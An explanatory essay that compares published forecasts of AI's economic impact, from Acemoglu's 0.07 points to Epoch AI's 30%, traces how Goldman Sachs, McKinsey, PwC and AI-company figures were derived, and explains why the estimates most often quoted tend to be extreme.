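# Why industry estimates of AI's economic impact tend to be extreme, and how to ground them in task-level data

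## The forecasts and the terms they use

Forecasts of the economic impact of artificial intelligence estimate how much more an economy will produce because people and firms use AI. Economists, international institutions, investment banks, consultancies and AI companies have published them, mostly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and most forecasts cover about ten years. The impact is usually measured as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. In the lowest forecasts, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth, too little to detect in the national accounts. In the highest, the economy grows by 30% a year, which would make it about fourteen times as large after a decade.

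### The spread

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected fourteen forecasts made between March 2023 and September 2025 and listed them under one heading, annual excess growth. The lowest comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. The highest comes from *GATE* (2025), a model of automation built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

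Two of the best-known forecasts in between come from companies. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), and the consultancy McKinsey published *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) a few months later. Others come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that projects the effects of economic policy. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled what happens if AI becomes able to do all human work.

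| Forecast | Year | Figure (% or points a year) | Quantity | Place and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.07 | Total factor productivity | US, ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP | US, to 2035 |
| IMF | 2025 | 0.2 | Productivity | Europe, five years |
| McKinsey | 2023 | 0.1–0.6 | Labor productivity | 47 countries, to 2040 |
| OECD | 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | Total factor productivity | US, ten years |
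| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | 1.5 | Labor productivity | US, ten years from widespread adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | 18 | GDP growth rate | Advanced economies, full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 30 | Growth rate of world product | World, by 2035 |

Twelve of Cunningham's fourteen entries lie between 0.07 and 2.8. The other two, 18 and 30, come from models in which AI eventually performs every task in the economy, so most of the spread comes from their different premise.

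The differences in the fourth column make the forecasts hard to compare. Some rows are about GDP, one is about world output, and the rest are about two different kinds of productivity. When Shenk (2026) drew a similar set of forecasts on one chart of US GDP in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he had to apply growth rates for the world, or for 47 countries, to the American economy. The last two rows also give total growth rates, while the others give additions to growth. World output has recently grown at about 3% a year, so GATE's 30% is an addition of about 27 percentage points.

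Some entries in the list are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions and "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts", and Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said that he does not personally expect 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, got the 2.5 in the list by assuming that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth and working out what would follow for GDP. They took the 1.5 partly from Goldman Sachs, so treating the BIS and Goldman Sachs estimates as independent counts some of the same evidence twice.

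### Tasks and productivity

Many of these forecasts start from lists of what people do at work. An occupation is a kind of job, such as teaching English at a college, and a task is one unit of work within it, such as preparing a test or marking an essay. The standard list for the United States is O*NET, a government database that describes the tasks of more than 900 occupations and rates work activities by difficulty on a seven-point scale. Completing tax forms for a small business is a 4, and serving as benefits director for a large computer sales firm is a 6. Forecasters prefer tasks to occupations because AI rarely takes on a whole job at once. For example, software may draft a college teacher's test but not help lead the class discussion.

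Acemoglu warns in a footnote that commentators use "productivity" for two common measures. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like.

For example, suppose 60% of the income a bakery generates goes to its workers and 40% to the owners of its ovens and premises. If the bakery adds 10% to its capital and the same staff bake 4% more bread in the same hours, labor productivity rises by 4%. TFP doesn't change, because a 10% increase in an input with a 40% share accounts for the full 4% increase in output. If the staff instead bake 4% more bread in the same hours just by scheduling their existing ovens better, both measures rise by 4%.

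The 60% in this example is the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, which is also about 60% for the US economy as a whole. Economists use it to convert a saving on labor into a saving on total cost. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) that current AI could add 1.8 points a year to US labor productivity growth. A journalist could just as accurately quote the same researchers' figure for the gain in TFP, which TIME reported as 1.1 points, or 1.8 times 0.6.

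Estimates for labor productivity are larger than those for TFP because firms that become more productive usually invest more, and the new equipment raises output per hour again. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP become 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity. In the published version of his paper, Acemoglu estimates that TFP will rise by at most 0.66% over ten years and GDP by 0.93% to 1.16%, or as much as 1.56% if AI attracts as much investment as earlier automation did. The 0.07 in Cunningham's list comes from an earlier draft, where the TFP figure was 0.71%.

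This matters for the most common comparison, between Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs. Goldman's headline figure of 1.5 points a year is for labor productivity, and it is more than twenty times Acemoglu's headline figure, which is for TFP. His GDP estimates are much closer in kind to the bank's measure, and using them reduces the ratio to between ten and sixteen. The difference in measures therefore explains a fair part of the gap, but a large disagreement about AI remains.

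### Levels and rates

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. If a new tool lets a firm produce 10% more, and the firm then improves at its old pace, that is a level effect. If the tool also helps the firm's engineers find improvements faster from then on, that is a growth effect, and it will eventually outweigh any one-time gain.

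Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek calculated an example of both effects in 2023. They supposed that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and that such work accounts for 60% of the economy's value, which would raise productivity by 18% (0.3 times 0.6), spread over ten years. Without AI, productivity growth of 1.5% a year would raise output by about a third in twenty years. Adding the 18% would make output nearly 60% higher. If faster innovation also added one point a year to growth, output would almost double. Cunningham lists this last case as 2.8 points a year, 1.8 from the level effect and 1 from the growth effect, although only the growth effect continues after the tenth year.

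Forecasters report some results as levels and others as annual rates, so readers need to convert between them. A 7% rise in the level of output over ten years is about 0.7 points a year if you divide by ten, or 0.68 if you account for each year's gain building on the one before. In the other direction, growth of 1.5 points a year for ten years means multiplying by 1.015 ten times, which gives a rise of about 16%. Simply multiplying or dividing by the number of years is accurate enough for small numbers but not for large ones. Growth of 30% a year for ten years is a rise of nearly 1,300%, while the shortcut gives 300%.

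Both of those examples are Goldman Sachs figures. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could raise annual world GDP by 7% over ten years and add 1.5 points a year to US labor productivity growth. News stories tend to treat the two as interchangeable, but the 7% works out to 0.7 points a year, less than half the US figure. The bank's corresponding estimate for all the countries it covers is 1.4 points a year, or about 15% over a decade, so the difference in countries covered does not explain the gap. The analysts present the 7% as following from that estimate and do not explain why it is only half as large.

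The starting date also matters. The bank's ten-year period begins whenever about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, two of the same economists gave a much lower figure tied to a calendar year, with AI adding 0.4 percentage points to US GDP growth by 2034.

Dollar amounts usually describe level effects. McKinsey estimated that generative AI's total benefits would be $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs equated 7% of world GDP with almost $7 trillion, so McKinsey's total is roughly 6% to 8% of one year's world output. That is a large sum, but it sounds much less dramatic as a percentage, and it can't be converted to a growth rate without knowing how many years the gains would take to arrive.

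Growth forecasts can also mislead readers who confuse percent with percentage points. In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote that AI could double US growth to 4% in 2027, as The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reported. The growth rate would rise by 100%, or two percentage points, and after one year the economy would be about 2% larger than it would have been otherwise.

### Industry estimates, and extremes at both ends

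Industry estimates are those from AI companies, investment banks and consultancies, which sell AI, finance it or advise clients on using it. Goldman Sachs and McKinsey therefore count as industry, while Epoch AI and the university economists do not. The two highest entries in Cunningham's list come from outside industry, and the Goldman Sachs and McKinsey estimates fall in the part of the range where most entries are.

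The larger industry claims appear in essays, interviews and posts by people who work on AI. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of growth of 10% to 15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they think growth of 4% to 5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

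It is hard to single out one figure as "Anthropic's estimate." Amodei's figure is 10% to 15%, while the company's researchers arrived at 1.8 points of labor productivity, which they said was not a prediction. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the company had cut the 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for tasks at which the AI fails. In September 2026 the company's research institute published Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), whose scenarios for 2030 range from less than half a point of extra growth to an economy growing by 15% a year.

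People inside AI companies do not all share their leaders' expectations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute and coauthors, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group, including AI company employees, was US GDP growth of 2.5% in 2030, about half a percentage point above the usual official and private projections. The survey included only 52 people from AI industry and policy combined, so it is only modest evidence of what the industry as a whole believes.

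An estimate is extreme if it depends on inputs well outside what the evidence supports, and a low estimate can be extreme too. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham criticizes most academic forecasts for assuming, in effect, that AI will not improve. He names Acemoglu's forecast and one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and estimated about ten times as much TFP growth.

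The complaint is partly fair to Acemoglu. His measure of which tasks AI can affect allows for expected improvements in the technology, but his figure for how much AI saves on each task comes from experiments published in 2023. He also sets aside the possibility that AI will transform scientific research, because he thinks advances on that scale are unlikely within ten years. In June 2026, after two years of better models, he still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

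## How banks, consultancies and AI companies reach their figures

The banks and consultancies have published enough of their methods for a reader to retrace most of the steps to their headline numbers. The figures from people at AI companies come mostly from public remarks and social media posts, and only one of the well-known figures is clearly based on a published model.

### Goldman Sachs: 300 million jobs, 1.5 points and 7%

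Hatzius and colleagues started from 39 broad work activities in O*NET, such as getting information or scheduling work. After reviewing earlier research on the likely uses of generative AI, they classified 13 as open to automation. All 13 involve handling information, such as processing data, checking documents against rules and keeping records.

They then assumed that AI could do these activities up to level 4 on O*NET's seven-point difficulty scale. For analyzing data, level 4 means something like working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is a 6, so they left it out. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations whose workers spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor.

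To estimate how much of each occupation's workload AI could take over, the analysts averaged over its essential tasks, giving more weight to important and complex ones. About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure, and in most of those AI could take over between a quarter and a half of the workload. Weighting occupations by employment, they estimated that AI could take over a quarter of all US work. The share was 46% in office administration and 44% in legal work, but only 6% in construction and 4% in maintenance and repair.

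The analysts next sorted jobs by the share of weighted tasks AI could do. If the share was at least half, they assumed AI would probably replace the worker. Between 10% and 49%, it would assist the worker, and below 10% it would make no difference. Under these rules, AI would replace 7% of US workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The analysts introduced the cut-offs "for illustration," but then used the 7% in their productivity estimate.

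The figure of 300 million jobs comes from extending the exposure estimate to other countries. The analysts adjusted for each country's mix of industries, assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies, and concluded that AI could automate 18% of the world's work. The figure counts full-time equivalents, so four jobs with a quarter of their work exposed count as one. It measures exposure and doesn't predict layoffs. The analysts expected most people in partly exposed jobs to keep them, and most displaced workers to find new ones eventually.

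To estimate productivity gains from exposure, they added up three effects: the labor firms save by replacing workers, the higher output of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers in new, slightly less productive jobs. Together, these raised annual productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points.

Most of that total comes from the people who stay in their jobs. When the analysts assumed that AI displaces nobody, the boost fell only to 1.2 points. They based the size of these workers' gains on five studies, dated 2019 to 2022, of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. In those studies, adoption raised a firm's annual productivity growth by 1.7 to 6.8 points, with a median of 2.6. The analysts therefore used task data mainly to estimate how many workers benefit, and relied on research on earlier AI for how much each of them gains. They acknowledged that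 the differences between old and new AI make it hard to extrapolate from these studies.

The result is also very sensitive to the difficulty cut-off. At level 2, where AI can do little more than skim a short article for its main point, the boost is 0.3 percentage points a year, compared with 2.9 at level 6. The analysts therefore wrote that the boost "could easily range from 0.3-3.0pp," but few people quote the range.

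#### When the ten years begin

The boost is forecast "following widespread adoption", so all of it could be decades away. Hatzius and colleagues found that productivity growth sped up about 20 years after the breakthroughs of the electric motor and the personal computer, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted each technology. The faster growth lasted about ten years, at around 1.5 points a year. Their own ten-year period also starts when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. If that took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the boost would run from about 2042 to 2052.

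The analysts thought chat interfaces could make adoption much faster this time, but they gave no starting date. They considered both the timing and AI's eventual abilities so uncertain that, when they published the estimate, they left it out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts. It is probably the most quoted bank forecast about AI.

#### Where the 7% comes from

The 7% figure is harder to reconstruct because the analysts don't show how they converted their worldwide productivity estimate, which comes to about 15% over a decade, into 7% of world GDP.

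One possible explanation is delay, because the forecast has emerging economies benefiting later than rich ones. In the scenario where the gains take 20 years to arrive, the US boost falls to 0.7 points a year, the same annual rate as 7% over ten years. The match may be a coincidence, and nothing in the analysis confirms that delay is the explanation.

Press accounts usually left out these details. Chief Investment Officer, a trade magazine, described a $7 trillion increase "over the next 10 years" with labor productivity growing by an extra 1.5% a year "along the way." This wording implies that the ten years begin immediately. It also pairs a global total with a US productivity figure that doesn't match it.

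#### Later bank figures

Goldman Sachs economists have since published two more figures, one that sounds larger than the original estimate and one that is smaller. The first, which Cunningham quotes, is that generative AI would be worth about $4.5 trillion a year to the US economy if it raised productivity by 15% over roughly ten years. This restates the original estimate, since 1.5 points a year for ten years is about 15%, and 15% of a $30 trillion economy is $4.5 trillion.

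Goldman Sachs's smaller figure is its forecast that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034. The bank expects the effect to become measurable in the US in 2027 and in other countries some years later, reaching an average of 0.3 points in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. Its economists still start from the finding that AI could ultimately automate about 25% of work tasks in rich countries. Their forecast is much lower because it takes into account when AI will be adopted.

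According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America economists called AI more powerful than electricity or the internet in May 2026 and wrote that the eventual productivity boom could be ten times larger than what the economy shows so far. They estimate the effect so far at 0.1%, so ten times that would be 1%, which is large but ordinary among bank and consultancy estimates.

### McKinsey: three totals and a growth rate

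McKinsey published three dollar totals in June 2023, each including the one before. All are amounts per year, and they cover different technologies.

McKinsey's smallest estimate is $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, the value of 63 "use cases." These are specific applications of generative AI to business problems, such as answering customers' questions or drafting software code. McKinsey's consultants estimated what each could be worth to the companies using it and added up the results across industries. For banking, they arrived at $200 billion to $340 billion a year if banks implemented the use cases fully. The total also assumes that companies implement all the use cases, with no date by which they would do so.

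The $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion total covers generative AI as a whole. It includes both the 63 use cases and the time workers could save on other activities, for instance by using word processors and email programs with built-in AI. Adding it to the use-case total would therefore count the use cases twice.

Generative AI accounts for only about a third of the largest total, or $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion out of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. The rest is the value McKinsey assigned to older kinds of AI and data analysis, such as software that forecasts demand or sets prices, which it put at $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion.

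Acemoglu confuses these totals in the introduction to his 2024 paper. He attributes the $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion to generative AI and describes it as coming on top of earlier estimates for automation, which makes McKinsey's claim for generative AI look about three times as large as it was. The mistake doesn't affect his own estimate, because he cites the figure only as an example of optimism, but it exaggerates the gap between his estimate and McKinsey's.

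O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI's Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts*, made a different mistake by writing that the global AI market "could soon rake in" the full amount annually. McKinsey was estimating benefits to the companies that use AI, which can be far larger than what they pay for it. World output was about $100 trillion, so an AI market of that size would take in the equivalent of a sixth to a quarter of it. O'Sullivan also added the word "soon".

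McKinsey's growth figures come from a separate analysis. Its researchers broke about 850 occupations into some 2,100 work activities and modelled when machines might take over each activity in 47 countries. Their scenarios for automating half of today's work activities ranged from 2030 to 2060, which is a large part of why the growth estimate for generative AI alone runs from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year through 2040. The estimate also depends on how workers use the time they save, because output won't rise much unless they put it into other productive work.

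McKinsey's upper estimate rises to more than three points a year when it includes every other automation technology, from robots to ordinary software. That is over five times its top estimate for generative AI alone, so a writer who wants a dramatic McKinsey number for "AI" can use the larger figure.

The growth rates and the dollar totals are consistent. Growth of 0.1 to 0.6 points a year from 2023 to 2040 would raise output by between 2% and 11%. The total for all generative AI is roughly 6% to 8% of world output, well inside that range. If all of it arrived by 2040, it would add roughly 0.35 to 0.45 points a year to growth. Expressed as a growth rate, McKinsey's total falls within the OECD's range for productivity, although in trillions of dollars it sounds more extreme than most academic forecasts.

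### PwC: up to 15 points by 2035

In April 2025 the accounting and consulting firm PwC announced that AI could raise world output by up to 15 percentage points over ten years. PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) compares this with the extra growth that industrialization brought in the 19th century. The 15-point figure comes from the best of three scenarios, and PwC put the gain at 8% and 1% in the other two.

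PwC's method in *Value in motion* began with workshops where participants imagined the next decade, in part by writing "headlines from the future." The workshops led to one scenario with high trust and international cooperation, one with regional rivalry, and one where companies use AI recklessly and the disappointing results reduce businesses' trust in reorganizing work around AI.

The modellers then simulated how individual companies adopt AI. They used "T-shirt sizes" from extra small to extra large to rate the links between variables such as investment, public trust and regulation, with each size twice as strong as the one before. In the best scenario, about two-thirds of companies use AI responsibly, and in the worst, about two-thirds do no more than the law requires. These proportions came from discussions with PwC's own experts. Finally, the modellers put the results into a standard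 model of world trade, which calculates how a change in one industry or country affects prices and output in the others.

The most important input is the productivity gain from adopting AI, which the modellers chose separately for each scenario. Adoption makes a firm 33% more productive in the best case, 17% in the middle one and 1% in the worst. World output rises by 15%, 8% and 1% respectively, which in the two better scenarios is a little under half of the assumed productivity gain. The scenarios also differ in climate policy and in how many new tasks people get for every ten that AI takes over (twelve, ten or eight), but most of the gap in output between the best and worst cases seems to come from the productivity assumption.

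PwC based its productivity inputs on research by the economist Dirk Czarnitzki and colleagues on firms that use AI. One of the five studies behind Goldman Sachs' estimate is by the same team. Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as with the Bank for International Settlements.

PwC equates the 15 points with about one point a year of extra growth, although a 15% rise over ten years would normally be 1.4 points a year. This is probably because the firm measures growth relative to output in 2023. If the world economy would grow by 30% between 2023 and 2035 without the AI boost and by 45% with it, the boost would raise output in 2035 by about 11.5%, or 0.9 points a year over the 12 years.

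Even this one point includes growth that ordinary forecasts already count. PwC's modellers cut a standard projection of world growth by 20% to avoid double counting, because the projection already assumed gradual technological progress, including in AI. This is sensible, but it means the 15 points are measured from a lowered baseline. If the standard projection were 3% a year, close to recent world growth, the cut would remove 0.6 points. PwC's best case would then be only about 0.4 points a year above the ordinary forecast. The firm took the 20% from a 2011 publication and acknowledges that nobody knows the true share.

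PwC also reduced the baseline by 6.8% for damage from climate change, using a 2024 paper that the journal *Nature* later retracted. In December 2025 the firm added a note about the retraction and said it would wait for the paper's revision before deciding whether to change its figures. It correctly pointed out that the three scenarios share the same baseline, so a correction wouldn't alter the comparison between them. The retraction therefore weakens PwC's projections of total world output in 2035 more than its estimate of what AI adds.

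### What people at AI companies have said

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most specific claim. On October 17, 2026, he told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) attributes the number to one of the company's internal economic models. Clark said that it "sounds very outlandish," but that it follows if the technology keeps getting better. GDP would have to grow by nearly 10% a year for four years to reach that level.

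The $44 trillion figure comes from the most extreme scenario in the published model by Korinek and colleagues. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026), the model's "modest" and "substantial" scenarios give $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion, all in 2025 prices. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports the three results as gains of 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% over GDP without AI. Removing the percentage gain from each total leaves about $33.6 trillion for the economy without AI in 2030. AI therefore contributes about $11 trillion in the extreme scenario, and the other $3 trillion or so of Clark's increase would happen without it.

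The extreme scenario would require AI to be doing nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, mostly in place of people. Unemployment would approach 12%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes this future as probably the result of self-improving AI systems. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the paper, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined."

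The first reports left out most of this. On the day of Clark's speech, The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) said the company's models forecast that AI could "nearly double" US output, although a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is only 47%. Nine days later, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that Clark expected this only "under singularity-like conditions," which usually means runaway progress by self-improving AI, but its headline omitted that condition.

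Dario Amodei's figure of 10% to 15% is a looser claim. Moll and Imas report him as saying that AI could push growth to "something like" that range, which sounds more like a rough estimate than a calculated result. In a later paper from his company, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 in the extreme scenario but stays outside his range in the modest and substantial ones. Anyone who cites the paper to support his range is therefore relying on the extreme case.

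Sholto Douglas's post is vaguer still. He recommended "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s," and Elon Musk endorsed the post. This is advice about which possibilities to take seriously, and Douglas didn't say how long a doubling would take. Moll and Imas assume one year, which gives their figure of 100% a year. But an economy that doubled twice during the 2030s would also fit Douglas's wording, and it would need to grow by only about 15% a year, the top of Amodei's range. His post is therefore too imprecise to compare with the estimates from banks and consultancies.

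Moll and Imas also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond." Epoch AI's GATE model gives the same 30% rate, also as a possibility.

Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, made the only one of these claims with a deadline in the near future. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reproduces his post of September 18, 2026: "My guess is that AI roughly doubles US GDP growth next year." He guessed that growth would rise from about 2% to about 4%, or possibly more, but gave no model or reasoning in the post. Two extra percentage points in 2027 would be five times what Goldman Sachs expects AI to add in 2034, and the bank doesn't expect to be able to measure any effect until 2027. Official statistics will show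 by early 2028 whether US growth reached 4%, though economists may still argue about how much of it came from AI. Nobody will be able to check most of the other figures for years, and some have no date.

### What each number counts

In the table below, a net figure counts only what AI adds to the whole economy. A gross figure either includes growth that would happen without AI or adds up gains (or exposed jobs) without subtracting anything that offsets them. "Potential" means the figure depends on conditions its authors did not predict would be met.

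| Figure | What it counts | Potential or forecast | Gross or net | Level or rate | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues: 300 million jobs | Exposed work worldwide, as full-time jobs | Potential | Gross | Level | No date |
| Hatzius and colleagues: 1.5 points | US labor productivity | Potential | Net | Rate | Ten years from widespread adoption |
| Hatzius and colleagues: 7% | World GDP | Potential | Net | Level | Ten years, start not given |
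| Goldman Sachs: 0.4 points | US GDP growth | Forecast | Net | Rate | 2034 |
| McKinsey: $2.6–4.4 trillion | 63 uses of generative AI | Potential | Gross | Level | No date |
| McKinsey: $6.1–7.9 trillion | All generative AI | Potential | Gross | Level | No date |
| McKinsey: $17.1–25.6 trillion | All AI and data analysis | Potential | Gross | Level | No date |
| McKinsey: 0.1–0.6 points | Labor productivity, generative AI only | Potential | Net | Rate | 2040 |
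| PwC: 15 points | World output, best of three scenarios | Potential | Net, from a lowered baseline | Level | 2035 |
| Clark: $44 trillion | Total US GDP, extreme scenario | Potential | Gross | Level | 2030 |
| Amodei: 10–15% | Total GDP growth | Potential | Gross | Rate | No date |
| Douglas: "doublings" | Total output | Potential | Gross | Rate, not specified | 2030s |
| Musk: 4% | Total US GDP growth | Forecast (a "guess") | Gross | Rate | 2027 |

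## Why published estimates run to extremes

Several of the best-known figures were originally fairly moderate. Hatzius and colleagues gave a range that started at 0.3 points a year, and McKinsey's growth rate for generative AI overlaps with the OECD's. Estimates must therefore run to extremes partly because of how people choose and repeat them. The rest of the explanation is that a small number of people, many of them at AI companies, do expect growth far above anything a rich country has sustained.

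### Commercial interest

AI companies need investors to pay for data centers years before the revenue arrives, and investors will pay more for a share of a larger market. Banks earn fees from arranging the financing. Consultancies sell advice to companies that worry about falling behind. These incentives can affect what the firms publish without anyone lying. An analyst who can defend either of two assumptions knows which one the sales team would prefer, and a firm with several results to promote will usually promote the most striking.

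One example is Bank of America's May 2026 report, whose main message Fortune called "a typically sweeping claim for a Wall Street bank." The report conceded that the measured effect so far was "small" compared with the excitement about AI. Both statements may be true, but the sweeping claim helps the bank's business more.

Commercial interest does not fit the evidence very well as a general explanation, though. If it were the main cause, the firms with the most to gain should have produced the largest estimates, but the two highest entries in Cunningham's list come from outside industry.

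The self-interest explanation fits better for executives such as Amodei and Musk, whose companies sell AI. Even for them, self-interest is hard to distinguish from sincere belief, because people who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to start AI companies. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning as a possible cause of unrealistic expectations, but it isn't their main explanation.

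### Potential becomes forecast

Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI "could eventually" raise annual world GDP by 7%, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Cunningham's longer collection of quotations. "Could eventually" means the 7% is a possibility with no date attached, so a writer who drops those words turns an estimate of potential into a forecast.

The same thing happens with jobs. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) criticizes alarming predictions for repeatedly blurring the difference between jobs AI could affect and jobs it will replace. Its examples include Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. For comparison, the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, and 6% if AI progress is very fast.

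Careful writers also drop the conditions attached to estimates. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a skeptic of explosive growth, summarizes Cunningham's chart by saying that AI insiders "just as uniformly believe" growth will be far above 3%, possibly as much as 30%. The 30% comes from GATE, a model whose results Epoch AI does not present as forecasts. The chart listed this output, which depends on the model's stated assumptions, among forecasts, and the essay then described it as part of what AI insiders as a group believe.

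### The largest estimate gets the attention

Suppose twenty research teams estimate AI's effect on annual growth, and their estimates scatter around one percentage point with a standard deviation of half a point. The largest estimate will probably be close to two points, even if nobody exaggerates. If reporters quote only that one, their readers will think the experts expect about twice as large an effect as they do.

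Headlines about the PwC and Anthropic figures similarly used the highest of three scenarios. A single academic paper can also contain a wide range of results to choose from. Asterisk describes a 2026 model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which growth passes 20% and heads toward infinity under some assumptions, and stays near its current rate under others.

Selection also draws attention to the lowest estimates. Acemoglu's 0.07 points, the lowest entry in Cunningham's list, is probably the most quoted academic estimate. Aghion and Bunel's far larger one gets less attention. A journalist who wants to show a disagreement tends to pair the lowest number with the highest, as Shenk does to get a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Of the proposed causes, only selection easily explains why estimates seem extreme in both directions.

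### Growth rates without levels

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They bet that most people would give much lower growth rates if asked in this order. That seems plausible, but they cite no experiment testing it.

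The required growth rate is higher if growth takes time to speed up. If an economy grows by 2% a year for the first five years, it has to grow by about 6.1% a year for the next ten to double within 15 years.

A growth rate can obscure how large an economy it implies. Moll and Imas interpret Sholto Douglas's "economic doublings" to mean that the economy would double every year through the 2030s, which would make it about a thousand times its starting size by the end of the decade. Someone who tried to describe what people would buy in that economy might well revise the rate.

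Small differences in annual growth also compound into large differences in the size of an economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists' forecast for 2050 under very fast AI progress puts annual growth one percentage point higher than their main forecast does. By 2050, that difference would make the US economy 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

Moll and Imas also point to a bet they have made that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Winning it would count against the most extreme forecasts but would do little to support their own baseline of 4% to 5%, because they would still win if growth reached 12%.

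### The view from inside an AI company

Moll and Imas give most weight to a simpler mistake, extrapolating from one's immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. The people who build AI write software, which was one of the first kinds of work that AI changed a great deal.

*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* gives two good examples of this kind of evidence. A colleague of the author announced at the end of a day that he had written 10,000 lines of production-ready code. At Davos, Amodei confirmed to the author that AI had written essentially all of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. Both examples are striking, but they are about programming and are much weaker evidence of AI's effect on hospitals, building sites or restaurants.

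Such an extrapolation can be far off. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy triples its output in two years, people who work there see growth of 200%, but the economy as a whole gains about 4%, or two points a year. That added growth ends when the industry's output stops rising.

In 2022, OpenAI researcher Mohammad Bavarian said he could see US growth rising from 2% or 3% to more than 20% within ten years, given the pace of AI development and the way demonstrations were turning into finished products. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) quotes his prediction and a doubtful reply from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen knew of no extreme growth figures from the fifty years after 1870, even though electricity and mass consumption created an entirely different world in that period. Bavarian's deadline is 2032, and US growth averaged 2.4% a year over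 the five years to 2025.

Moll and Imas add that the elegant mathematics of growth theory may sway some people. In many models, AI that can replace workers removes the main limit on growth, so output explodes once automation goes far enough. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the group's researchers expected this from GATE but were surprised by how quickly it happened. With the default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. This unexpected result may reflect a real feature of the economy or something missing from the model.

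### What AI company staff forecast when asked

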